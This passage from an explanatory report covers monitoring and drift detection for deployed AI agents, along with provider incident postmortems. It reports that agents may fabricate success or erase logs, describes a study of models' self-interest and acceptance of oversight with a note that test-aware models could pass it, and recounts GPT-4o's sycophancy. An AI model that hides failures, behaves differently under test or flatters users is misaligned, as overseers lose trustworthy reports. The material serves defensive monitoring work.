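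*Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (Siddharth, Garai and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM system that lacks this link. Its six agents help engineers analyse monitoring data from several products. An orchestrator passes tasks to the others through Agent2Agent (A2A), Google's 2025 protocol for communication between agents. Five of the six agents record their model and tool calls with software built on OpenTelemetry, but each writes to its own log. To follow one request, an engineer has to join the logs of every agent the request reached. The researchers note that passing the trace context over A2A would let engineers follow a request directly.

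Some requests in this system involve all six agents. For example, a question about costs goes from the orchestrator to agents that generate schemas, map them, write queries, draw charts and recommend which traces to delete. The paper lists five agents that record their calls, but the schema generation agent is not one of them, so even carefully joining their records would probably leave a gap near the start of the request.

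Joining logs is even harder when they share no request ID. The engineer then has to match entries by time and content, and can easily confuse two customers who report broken kettles in the same minute.

A trace ID covers one request, but a customer may write several times about the same kettle. The monitoring company Honeycomb therefore requires a conversation ID on every span, so that its software can group the traces. Even a trace with every span is not enough to establish which agent caused a failure.

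### What traces miss

Span 8 would have had the status "success" even if the payment agent had refunded the wrong order. To catch such a mistake, the shop has to record the results of checks, such as whether the order belonged to this customer and whether total refunds exceeded the price. Wang and colleagues point to WebTestPilot, a testing system that infers from written specifications what should be true before and after each step on a website. The shop's engineers could write most of the equivalent checks for refunds by hand.

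Old information can also cause a failure many steps after the agent read it. Suppose the policy agent looked up an order while the parcel was in transit and saved "not yet delivered" to memory. Two days later the customer reports the damage, and the agent refuses a refund on the grounds that the parcel hasn't arrived. The new trace shows a sensible decision based on an outdated fact, but the step that stored the fact is in an earlier trace. If each memory entry includes its date and the ID of the trace that wrote it, the engineer can find that step.

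A model's written reasoning is an incomplete record of why it acted. Wang and colleagues suggest also recording the model's internal states and the scores it gives to each token, which could reveal uncertainty that doesn't appear in the text. Deployers can collect the internal states only if they run an open-weight model themselves.

Finally, spans can disappear. *OpenTelemetry Collector*, a blog post about the software that gathers and forwards these records, describes an incident in which the software ran short of memory and silently dropped spans. A missing refund span is therefore weak evidence that no refund took place, and the payment company's records are a better check.

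### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

Unlike ordinary software, a capable agent might try to hide its errors. In *Towards an Agent Operating System*, Steinder and Franke (2026) argue from earlier studies that agents under pressure may fabricate success or suppress evidence of failure, and conclude that the platform beneath the agent has to keep the record. For the refund service, this means the harness or a gateway records each tool call as it passes through and immediately sends the entry to a machine the agents have no credentials for. This matters most for coding agents, which can often edit any file on the machine where they run, including logs.

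In tests by Wang and colleagues, an audit record that the agent couldn't erase showed the unsafe updates made during runs that ended in the correct state.

An *append-only* log accepts new entries but doesn't allow anyone to edit or delete old ones. An administrator with enough access might still get around that rule, so some logs also use a *hash chain*. Each entry rₙ gets a hash computed from its own contents and the hash before it:

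hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, rₙ)

If someone changes the refund in entry 500 from £192 to £129, h₅₀₀ no longer matches, and neither does any later hash. A person who controls the whole log could recompute all of these hashes. The shop can guard against this by regularly sending the latest hash to an outside party, because a rewritten chain would not match the copy. The chain can't reveal an action that nobody recorded, or correct an entry that was false from the start.

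### Evidence and personal data

The refund trace contains a customer's name, address and complaint, and perhaps a photograph of her kitchen. By default, OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out system prompts, messages and model outputs because of storage costs, regulation and the need to control who can read them. Tool arguments and results are also optional. A default trace would show that the payment agent called the refund tool and how long the call took, but not which order it refunded or how much it paid. The engineer couldn't use it to replay the run or answer the complaint. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the detector that caught all 72 planted faults used messages, tool calls, tool results and snapshots of the system's state, most of which a default trace lacks.

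For production systems that handle sensitive data or large volumes, OpenTelemetry recommends storing message content separately and putting a reference to it on each span. Most engineers can then study timings and errors without reading anyone's messages, which only a few people can access. OpenTelemetry's conventions don't yet define a standard format for those references.

*Redaction* removes or replaces personal details before storage. The shop could swap each name for a code and keep the list matching codes to names elsewhere. But redaction can destroy evidence. If an attacker hid instructions in the address field, a filter that deletes addresses would delete those instructions too.

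Deletion conflicts with the hash chain too, since removing a customer's message from an old entry breaks every later hash. The shop can instead chain only a hash of the message and keep the text in the separate store, so that it can delete the text and still verify the chain. A short item such as a phone number needs a random value mixed in before hashing, and the shop must delete that value along with the text. Otherwise, anyone could recover the phone number by hashing every possible number and comparing the results.

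Full traces also grow quickly. OpenTelemetry's field for input messages holds the whole chat history sent to the model, so the record of each call repeats the text of earlier ones. If an agent's first call has 4,000 tokens of context and each of 49 further calls adds 500, storing every input in full takes 812,500 tokens, or about 3.3 MB at four bytes per token. Storing only the new text takes 28,500 tokens, or about 0.1 MB, and leaves fewer copies of the customer's name to delete.

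*Sampling*, which keeps only a fraction of traces, saves more space but loses most traces of rare faults. If the shop handles 2,000 requests a day and one in 1,000 goes wrong, a 1% sample would catch one faulty run every 50 days on average. The agents also have to agree on whether to keep each request's trace, which is why the trace context includes a flag. If three agents each kept 10% of their spans independently, only 0.1% of requests would have a complete trace.

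It is safer to keep the trace of every run that moves money or changes a record, and to sample the runs that only look something up. Many teams would rather keep every trace that contains an error and sample the rest, but this can miss an agent's worst mistakes, which often return success codes.

How long to keep traces depends on how long problems take to be noticed. The insurance team in Pan and colleagues' study found that some errors show up only as financial losses. Dey and Viradecha audited Agentverse, an agent-hosting platform whose registry listed more than 36,000 agents in early 2026. The platform kept logs only for a rolling window and offered no way to search them. A deployer that learned of a bad decision after the logs had expired would have no logs to examine unless it had kept its own copy.

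Data-protection law is a reason to keep logs for less time, although other rules require some companies to keep them for a minimum period. The shop could delete messages and photographs once the period for disputing a refund has passed, and keep the span IDs, manifest identifiers, amounts and approvals for several years. It could then still show who approved the £129 refund, but not what the customer wrote to justify it.

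## How can a change in behaviour be detected?

Suppose a dashboard shows that the refund service handled 90% of requests correctly last month and 87% this month, even though the shop released no changes. The drop may be due to chance. If it is real, it could have at least five causes, each of which needs a different fix.

| Cause | Example | Distinguishing signal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changed user inputs | A faulty batch of kettles brings in more disputed claims | The mix of requests has changed, but success within each type is steady |
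| Provider's silent update | The model reads the 30-day rule more strictly | Fixed prompts sent straight to the model, without the harness, get different answers |
| Changed tool or data source | The courier's page no longer shows delivery dates | Fixed tests fail with live tools and pass with recorded tool results |
| Accumulated memory | The agent saved a wrong note about photographs | Fixed tests fail with the current memory and pass with an old copy |
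| Changed grader | The model that scores transcripts has a new version | Old transcripts get new scores |

Each comparison changes one thing and keeps the rest the same, so the shop needs old copies of everything in its release manifest. Causes can also combine, for example when an updated model writes worse notes to memory.

Machine learning researchers also speak of *concept drift*, which Nicholson describes as a change in the relationship between inputs and the right answers. If a new consumer law extended the refund period to 60 days, customers would write the same messages and the agent would give the same replies, but some of those replies would now be wrong. Fixed tests would still pass because their expected answers would also be out of date, so somebody has to check recent cases against the current rules.

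### Fixed prompts and live traffic

A team can watch for a change in two basic ways. The first is to send the same test prompts on a schedule, perhaps every night, and compare the results with earlier ones. Because the inputs are constant, any difference larger than the usual random variation comes from the system. This method only detects changes in situations that the tests cover. If no test involves a customer with two open claims, the team won't learn that the agent has started to confuse the claims.

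The second method is to score a sample of live traffic, which can include requests that nobody thought to test. But the inputs change from day to day, so the cause of a lower score is unclear, and there are no prewritten correct answers to compare the agent's responses with.

An average over all traffic can also hide a fault that affects one kind of request. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) simulated a mild fall in quality within a single topic. A monitor that tracked each topic separately detected the fall, but one that pooled all the topics never did, even when an expensive grader scored 30% of the items.

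### The drift statistic D

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a simple measure of how much an update changes a system's decisions:

D = Pr[g₁(x) ≠ g₂(x)]

Here x is a request drawn from the system's usual traffic, and g₁(x) and g₂(x) are the outcomes that the old and new versions choose, such as answering, refusing, passing the case to a person or authorising an action. D is the probability that the two versions choose different outcomes on the same request. A team estimates D by running both versions on its regression set (a fixed collection of tasks for testing new versions) and counting the disagreements. If 12 of 400 requests get different outcomes, the estimate is 3%.

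A nonzero D may reflect an improvement. For example, the 12 requests could be valid claims that the old version refused and the new one pays. The team can therefore use D only to find which cases to read. D also misses any change that leaves the type of outcome the same, such as when both versions approve a refund but one pays £129 and the other £192. Abbas and colleagues therefore recommend scoring correctness as well.

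Random variation also causes differences between runs. If an agent approves a borderline request 90% of the time and refuses it 10% of the time, two runs of the same version will differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). A team should measure how often two runs of the old version differ, then check whether runs of the new version differ from runs of the old one more often than that.

### The 2023 comparison of GPT versions

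*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It used a forerunner of D called mismatch, which is the share of prompts on which two versions give different final answers. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. In a second mathematical task, 67.6% of GPT-4's answers changed.

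Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. The essay *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that the first version of the study had tested only prime numbers. In a test that also included 500 composite numbers, the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite", so most of the apparent collapse in accuracy was a switch from one guess to the other. The study had also marked code as a failure if the model put other text around it, without checking whether the code was correct. The essay concluded that the model's behaviour had changed but that there was no evidence of a loss of capability.

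The revised study, the source of the figures above, added 500 composites and still found a large fall. The choice of composites probably explains the difference. The essay used only numbers with no factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random. Half of theirs would therefore have been even and easy to recognise.

The distinction between behaviour and capability matters less to a deployer. If the extra text around the code crashes its software, the product is broken whether or not the model's capability has changed. But the study compared two dated snapshots that OpenAI offered at the same time, so it is evidence that versions differ, not that a model changed under a fixed name.

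### How many runs does it take?

To tell whether a fall from 90% to 87% is real, a team needs far more runs than most would guess. The usual formula for comparing two success rates is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where n is the number of independent runs of each version and p₁ and p₂ are the success rates. The value of z₁ depends on how many false alarms the team will accept. It is 1.96 for a two-sided test at 5% significance, which raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. The value of z₂ depends on the test's *power*, its chance of detecting a change that is real, and is 0.84 for 80% power. This gives

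n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0900 + 0.1131) / 0.03² ≈ 1,770.

If the shop grades 100 requests a day, collecting that many after the change will take about 18 days. Detecting a fall to 80% would take only about 200 runs per version, while detecting a fall to 89% would take nearly 15,000. A team with a modest grading budget can therefore detect a large fall within days but may never confirm a small one.

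The runs also have to be independent. Running one task 1,770 times gives a precise success rate for that task but little information about others. Rewording a question doesn't fully solve this. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found that the similarity between paraphrases of one question multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. At a factor of three, a comparison that needed 1,770 runs would need more than 5,000. Running both versions on the same tasks reduces the number of runs needed, which is why tests before a release usually do so.

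### The cost of testing every day

A daily test at 5% significance raises a false alarm on about one day in 20 when nothing is wrong. With 30 independent daily tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. Li examined what he describes as the usual industry practice for monitoring a grader, repeating a 5% test on a rolling window each time a new score arrives. This practice raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing changed. Engineers who get that many false alarms will probably start to ignore them.

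One remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of 30 tests would use 0.17%. This keeps the month's total risk of a false alarm at 5% or below, but it doubles the runs needed to about 3,600 per version, and the team has to fix the number of tests in advance.

A sequential method lets the team look after every run. The method Li uses works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The monitor starts with a stake of W₀ = 1 and updates it after each run:

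Wₙ = Wₙ₋₁ × [1 + λ(0.9 − xₙ)]

Here xₙ is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails, and λ is the size of the bet, which the monitor must choose before seeing the result. With λ = 1, each failure multiplies the stake by 1.9 and each success by 0.9. If the true success rate is still 90%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1, so the stake does not grow on average. The team raises an alarm if the stake reaches 20. A theorem called Ville's inequality guarantees that, if the success rate is still 90%, the chance of this *ever* happening is at most 1 in 20, however often anyone checks.

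If the success rate falls to 80%, the stake reaches 20 after roughly 70 runs. If it falls to 87%, a bet of λ = 1 is too large and the stake tends to shrink, but with λ = 1/3 the stake reaches 20 after roughly 650 runs. These run counts are lower than the formula's partly because the calculation assumes the old success rate is known to be exactly 90%, while a real team would have to estimate it. Li's monitor sets each bet from the results so far.

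The stake also tends to shrink while the system is healthy, so a fault that begins after a year without faults takes longer to detect than one that begins on the first day. Restarting the monitor every month would fix this, but each restart adds a new 5% risk of a false alarm.

### Tracking log probabilities

A deployer that suspects a silent update could first check what the provider reports. OpenAI's older API returns a field called system_fingerprint, which is supposed to identify the configuration that served a request. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 of these values between March and May 2026 by sending one unchanging prompt to six model names. Even the names that pin a dated snapshot returned between 37 and 163 different values, and no value accounted for more than 18.8% of the responses for any name, so an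 alarm triggered by changes in this field would go off constantly.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a much better signal. Some APIs return the logarithms of the model's highest token probabilities (between 5 and 20 of them). A small change to the model can shift these numbers without changing the chosen word. The numbers also fluctuate between identical requests, so the test has to compare averages:

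1. Send the prompt "x", ask for one token of output with its log probabilities, and repeat to build up a sample. Do the same at a later time.
2. Average each token's log probability within each sample. If a token is missing from one response, use the lowest value in that response.
3. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all tokens. Call the result S.
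4. Pool the responses, split them at random into two groups many times, and compute S for each split. The p-value is the share of random splits with an S at least as large as the real one. A small p-value is evidence of a change.

The researchers tested this on 290 altered copies of five small open-weight models. They fine-tuned some copies (trained them further), added random noise to the weights of others, and deleted some weights from the rest. The rival methods compared either accuracy on 100 algebra questions or the text of answers to 25 prompts. In the table, AUC is the probability that a method gives a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

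| Method | AUC | Yearly cost of hourly tests on one model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Text of answers | 0.670 | $146 |

The uncertainty ranges of the top two methods overlap, so the clearer advantage is cost. Log probabilities also revealed smaller changes. They reliably detected the deletion of about 0.1% of a model's weights, while the algebra test reliably detected deletions only at about 6% and the text comparison only at half. All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that alters a model far less.

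The researchers then checked 189 endpoints (each a model as served by one provider) every hour for more than four months, collecting over 1.7 million responses from ten providers. They flagged a change only when S was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint and also large in absolute terms. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of the changes affected open-weight models. The sample partly explains this, because endpoints outside OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure made up about three quarters of the total tracking time. But the open-weight endpoints also had a higher rate, with about 1.1 suspected changes per year of tracking, compared with about 0.3 at those three companies. OpenAI's 19 endpoints had no suspected changes.

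No provider confirmed any of the changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. A flagged change may also be harmless. In one case the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, which probably reflects a superficial change in how the software splits text. The findings are good evidence that models change under fixed names, but they provide almost no evidence on whether users got worse answers. An alarm of this kind would give the refund shop a reason to run its own fixed tests.

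Many deployers can't use the method because it needs log probabilities, which only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter returned. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes an alternative that needs only the output text. It searches for prompts on which a model's top tokens are nearly tied, so that a slight change to the model changes which token it outputs. This performed about as well as methods that use log probabilities, at a thirtieth of the cost of the next best text-only method. But its sensitivity depends on a low temperature, a setting that Anthropic's newest API no longer accepts.

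*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a more expensive monitor that avoids this problem. It makes 800 short requests every few hours, converts the answers into vectors and compares their distribution with a baseline, using a sequential method to limit false alarms. In controlled tests it detected a new model, a new version, different serving software and lower numerical precision at the next check. A temperature change from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 checks to detect. In December 2025 the monitor flagged a change at the hosting company Parasail. The model itself had not changed, but Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed, a rare case of a provider verifying an outside alarm.

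Legal terms may discourage such monitoring. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine providers restrict benchmarking, either explicitly or through broad clauses about competing products.

### Drift in a model's disposition

An agent can become less safe while its success rate stays the same, for instance by complying with more harmful requests. Kaplan uses *disposition* to mean a model's stable tendencies, such as whether it refuses dangerous requests or accepts being shut down. In October 2026, Kaplan published an instrument for detecting changes in these tendencies.

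The instrument has 30 questions on each of two tendencies, with each question worded six ways, and a second model classifies the replies. The tendencies are self-interest, meaning whether the model seeks more resources or access than its task needs, and acceptance of human oversight. The instrument also includes 35 harmful requests. To calibrate it, Kaplan first compared pairs of samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. On self-interest, only 2 of 40 comparisons showed a significant difference, as expected by chance. He then created drift of known strength by fine-tuning models on 6,000 medical answers, a chosen share of which were subtly harmful.

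The smallest drift he could reliably detect on self-interest was about 3 percentage points for a model that nearly always gave the acceptable answer, and 6.5 to 11 points for models whose answers varied more. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of acceptable answers on self-interest for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model that can reason before it answers.

| Harmful share of training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
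| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

With reasoning on, the model trained on 75% harmful advice was indistinguishable from one trained only on good advice. With reasoning off, the same model gave far fewer acceptable answers. In a separate experiment, 256 tokens of reasoning were enough to hide about four fifths of the drift. Kaplan doesn't know why reasoning hides the drift. A deployer might test a model at its default setting, then reduce the reasoning to save money and expose behaviour that didn't appear in the test. Safety tests should therefore cover every reasoning setting that the deployer uses.

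An overall score can also hide drift in individual tendencies. In a preliminary run that measured seven tendencies, the combined score barely moved while the self-interest score worsened by about 18 points.

The evidence comes from two small models that Kaplan changed on purpose. He did not test providers' updates. The questions also look like test questions, so a model that behaves better when it recognises a test could pass them.

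### When the grader changes

Most of these methods need a way to score the answers. Ordinary code can check whether a refund exceeded the price, and it will give the same result next year. But code can't easily check whether a reply explained the refund rules correctly, so teams use a language model for that.

A model grader can be consistent without being accurate. When Kaplan's classifier scored the same 600 replies twice, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. But it labelled only 77% of medical answers from a dataset of harmful advice as harmful. He argues that such errors largely cancel when the same grader scores a model before and after a change. This seems right for most errors, though a grader that can't recognise a certain kind of harm will also miss an increase in it. The argument also fails if the grader changes between the two measurements.

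*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared the scores that old and new versions of three open-weight models gave to the same machine-learning research proposals. The new Qwen model was more lenient than the old one by about a third of a standard deviation, although many teams assume that newer graders are stricter. The new Gemma model was stricter on a specially built test set, but not clearly so on ordinary proposals.

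Mistral's update was much worse. The new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. It still wrote a specific, sensible explanation for each score, so a person who read a few of them might not have noticed the problem. The same version could still tell good code from bad in a code-review task, so a grader's record on one task is a poor guide to how well it will do on another.

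The right response to a new grader depends on how the scores changed. If they all moved up or down together, the team can adjust them. If the order of the items changed, no adjustment will restore the old ranking, and the team has to score the old items again with the new grader. If the new grader gives nearly every item the same score, the team shouldn't use it for that task. Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 calls to tell these cases apart before switching graders. They set its thresholds after seeing some of their data, but the check also gave the right diagnosis on two later pairs of models.

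That check works for a planned switch. To detect a silent one, Li keeps a fixed set of items that people have already scored and has the current grader rescore them at regular intervals. Changes to the product can't affect these *anchors*, so if the gap between the grader's scores and the human scores changes, the grader must have changed. Li runs one sequential monitor on the anchors and another on live traffic. If the anchor alarm comes first, or within a set window after the live alarm, the system attributes the change to the grader.

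In 60 runs that switched the grader from one Gemini version to another, the method always detected the change and never attributed it to the product. When Li instead gave the grader stricter instructions, which also lowered the live scores, the method correctly identified the grader as the cause in 110 of 120 runs. The team has to rescore the anchors often enough to detect a change in the grader before the live monitor raises a misleading alarm, or soon after. If the grader and the product change at about the same time, the method identifies only the grader as the cause, so the team should test the product again after fixing the grader.

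Anchors can't solve every problem with graders, because a grader can become unreliable without changing. *PromptOps* (2026) uses the term *judge drift* for a fixed grader that agrees less and less with human judgement because the cases or the rules have changed. If the shop starts selling furniture, its grader may misjudge claims about damage in assembly while its scores on the old kettle cases stay the same. The shop would discover this only if people kept grading a sample of new cases.

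## Why have faults in deployed agents gone unnoticed for weeks?

Model providers have more traffic, more engineers and better access to their own systems than any shop that uses an agent for refunds, yet some of their faults have stayed in production for weeks. Users usually noticed something early on, and the delay came while the company worked out whether their complaints described a real fault and then looked for the cause.

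The table lists nine faults at three companies. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are coding agents. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is a chatbot that also replies to posts on the social network X.

| Fault | Live | Days | Reach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o became too eager to please | 24–29 April 2025 | 5 | ChatGPT users |
| Someone altered Grok's prompt | From 14 May 2025 | 1 or 2 | Grok's replies on X |
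| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August – 4 September 2025 | 30 | Up to 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in an hour |
| Wrong characters in output | 25 August – 2 September 2025 | 8 | Some requests to three Claude models |
| Compiler fault | 26 August – 12 September 2025 | 17 | Claude Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 |
| Codex removed library settings | 1 October 2025 – 9 January 2026 | 100 | Codex users with certain GPU or maths libraries |
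| Lower reasoning effort | 4 March – 7 April 2026 | 34 | Claude Code users who kept the default |
| Agent lost its earlier reasoning | 26 March – 10 April 2026 | 15 | Claude Code sessions left idle for over an hour |
| Word limit | 16–20 April 2026 | 4 | Claude Code users |

Eight of these faults are known because the companies published accounts of them, and the Codex fault is known because an outside developer traced it. Companies that publish nothing are missing from the table, so it can't show how common such faults are or whether these three companies have more of them than their competitors.

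### Anthropic's servers in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three faults in the systems that serve its models. In the first, which began on 5 August, 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 went to servers meant for much longer conversations. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August sent many more requests there, and the share peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Routing was "sticky", so a user whose first request went to the wrong server would probably have later ones sent there too. As a result, some people got poor answers repeatedly while others saw nothing wrong.

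The second fault was a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word.

The history of the third bug began in December 2024, when engineers found that the TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature 0. The model computed probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to 32 bits. Different parts of the calculation could then rank different tokens highest. The engineers added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025 when they rewrote the code to fix the precision problem. The workaround had also been hiding a bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the top tokens, which returned completely wrong results at certain batch sizes. The same prompt could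 work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the outcome.

Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and tried changes on small groups first. The benchmarks missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and could still pass. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately linked them to that day's load-balancing change, which looked routine.

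Finding one fault did not reveal the others. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes an early notice from Anthropic about a fault in Opus 4.1 that lasted 56.5 hours. By the time it ended, a separate fault had been sending requests to the wrong servers for more than three weeks. Anthropic's status log, *Model output quality* (2025), marks the incident as resolved on 17 September, although the routing fix was still being rolled out to Amazon's cloud platform.

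Afterwards Anthropic switched to an exact method for finding the top tokens and developed evaluations that better distinguish working servers from broken ones. It also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems and to build tools for investigating complaints without weakening users' privacy.

### A hundred days in Codex

Complaints about Codex increased around the launch of the GPT-5-Codex model on 15 September 2025, although OpenAI saw no problem in its own use or its main product metrics. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes the investigation that followed. OpenAI moved all its staff to the setup that customers used, and removed more than 60 feature flags (switches that turn parts of the software on or off) to narrow down the possible causes. A new feedback command let engineers trace a complaint to the exact hardware that served the conversation.

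The team found several smaller problems rather than one large fault. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so OpenAI retired it. Accuracy fell when Codex repeatedly condensed a long conversation to fit the context limit, which happened in more sessions over time. A bug in token selection made the model switch languages mid-answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Customers had also connected more tools to Codex, so part of the apparent decline may have come from changes in how people used it.

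The investigation missed a fault that had been live since 1 October. The outside developer johnzfitch explains in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* that Codex had begun deleting certain environment variables when it started. Environment variables are settings that a program passes to any program it launches, and the deleted ones specified where to find shared libraries. Without them, some scientific software could not find its fast maths or GPU libraries and used slow substitutes without giving an error message. In the developer's test, one calculation took 2.71 seconds instead of 0.24.

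Tibo's team had run evaluations on every Codex version from 0.40 onwards, including 0.43, the first with this fault. They presumably missed it because their test machines didn't need those variables. Codex also deleted the variables before most of its logging started, so the logs were little help. The developer reported the cause on 8 January 2026 and OpenAI merged a fix the next day, which its release notes confirm. An engineer wrote in the message attached to the fix that the deletion had been a general security precaution, not a response to a known threat.

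This fault can't explain the complaints from September, because it shipped two weeks after they increased. But it shows that strong engineers can investigate full-time for a week and still miss a fault that depends on the user's machine.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, traces a new wave of complaints to three changes. This time the faults were in the harness, and the servers and the API were working normally. The faults also affected Cowork (another Anthropic agent) and the Agent SDK (a toolkit for building agents).

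In February Anthropic set Claude Code's reasoning effort to high for its new model, Opus 4.6. For some users, the model thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results on most tasks but was much faster, so on 4 March the company made medium the default and explained the change in a dialog box. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people did not change it, and on 7 April the company restored the old default. Its tests had detected the loss of quality, but it had wrongly assumed that users would accept this in return for speed.

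The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. The harness normally keeps the model's reasoning in the context so that the model can later see why it made an edit. Anthropic drops its cached calculations after a period of inactivity, so the server has to process the whole conversation again when a user returns. To reduce this processing, Claude Code was supposed to clear old reasoning once when a session resumed after more than an hour. Instead, it cleared reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the latest block. If the user sent a message in the middle of a tool call, the agent lost even its reasoning from the current turn.

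The agent kept working with less and less record of its own decisions. It seemed forgetful and repetitive to users, and it made odd tool choices. Removing text from the context also made the cached calculations useless, which Anthropic believes is why some customers reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

The bug had passed human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's staff. A test that starts a new session and finishes within an hour would never trigger it. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to reproduce. One was an internal-only server experiment. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. They took more than a week to find the cause. Anthropic later ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty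 change. The reviewer found the bug when it used Opus 4.7 and had access to all the relevant code, but not when it used Opus 4.6.

The third change was a line added to the system prompt on 16 April. Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, so the line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure each one's effect. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April. The company did not name the evaluation or give the number of runs. The drop may be due to chance, though a similar fall in two models makes that less likely.

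Anthropic plans to have more of its staff use the exact public version of Claude Code, and to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also promised to gradually roll out any change that might reduce the model's intelligence.

### The outside analysis of Claude Code's logs

While Anthropic was investigating, one of its customers, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, published evidence from her own logs on GitHub (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*). She found that Claude Code had moved from a "research-first" style, in which it read several files before changing anything, to an "edit-first" style. She also found that it made more mistakes, stopped too early more often and needed more correction. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026),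 her analysis covered 6,852 session files, 17,871 blocks of reasoning and 234,760 tool calls.

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied that Laurenzo had probably misread part of the data. He said the model was reasoning as much as before, but that Claude Code no longer showed users all of its reasoning. This is a reasonable objection to her estimate of how deeply the model thought. It matters much less for the finding that the agent read fewer files before editing, because hiding the reasoning does not change the record of tool calls.

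The dates don't match Anthropic's explanation perfectly. Laurenzo placed the shift between late February and early March, so some of it came before the change of 4 March. One possible cause is "adaptive thinking", which lets the model decide how much to reason. Cherny said it arrived with Opus 4.6 in early February, but Anthropic did not list it among the faults. Laurenzo's data are good evidence that the agent's behaviour changed, but they don't show that the three published faults caused all of the change.

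Other outside figures are weaker evidence. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, cites tests by the security company Veracode in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks. But the older Opus 4.1 did so in 51% and Sonnet 4.5 in 50%, so the tests show almost no change between models. The head of another security firm said his team had measured a 47% drop in code quality, but the article does not explain how they measured it.

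Anthropic's first replies made the dispute worse. Nolan reports that the company first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, then described some of the changes as improvements it had announced in its changelog. Many customers suspected that Anthropic was saving computing power. The company denied this to the news site Axios (*Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users*, 2026) a week before it published its findings.

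### Faults that surfaced within days

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it *sycophantic*. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The release finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night as a stopgap, and on Monday it started rolling back to the previous model, which took about a day.

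OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's sycophancy to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers that earned a thumbs-up, and people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

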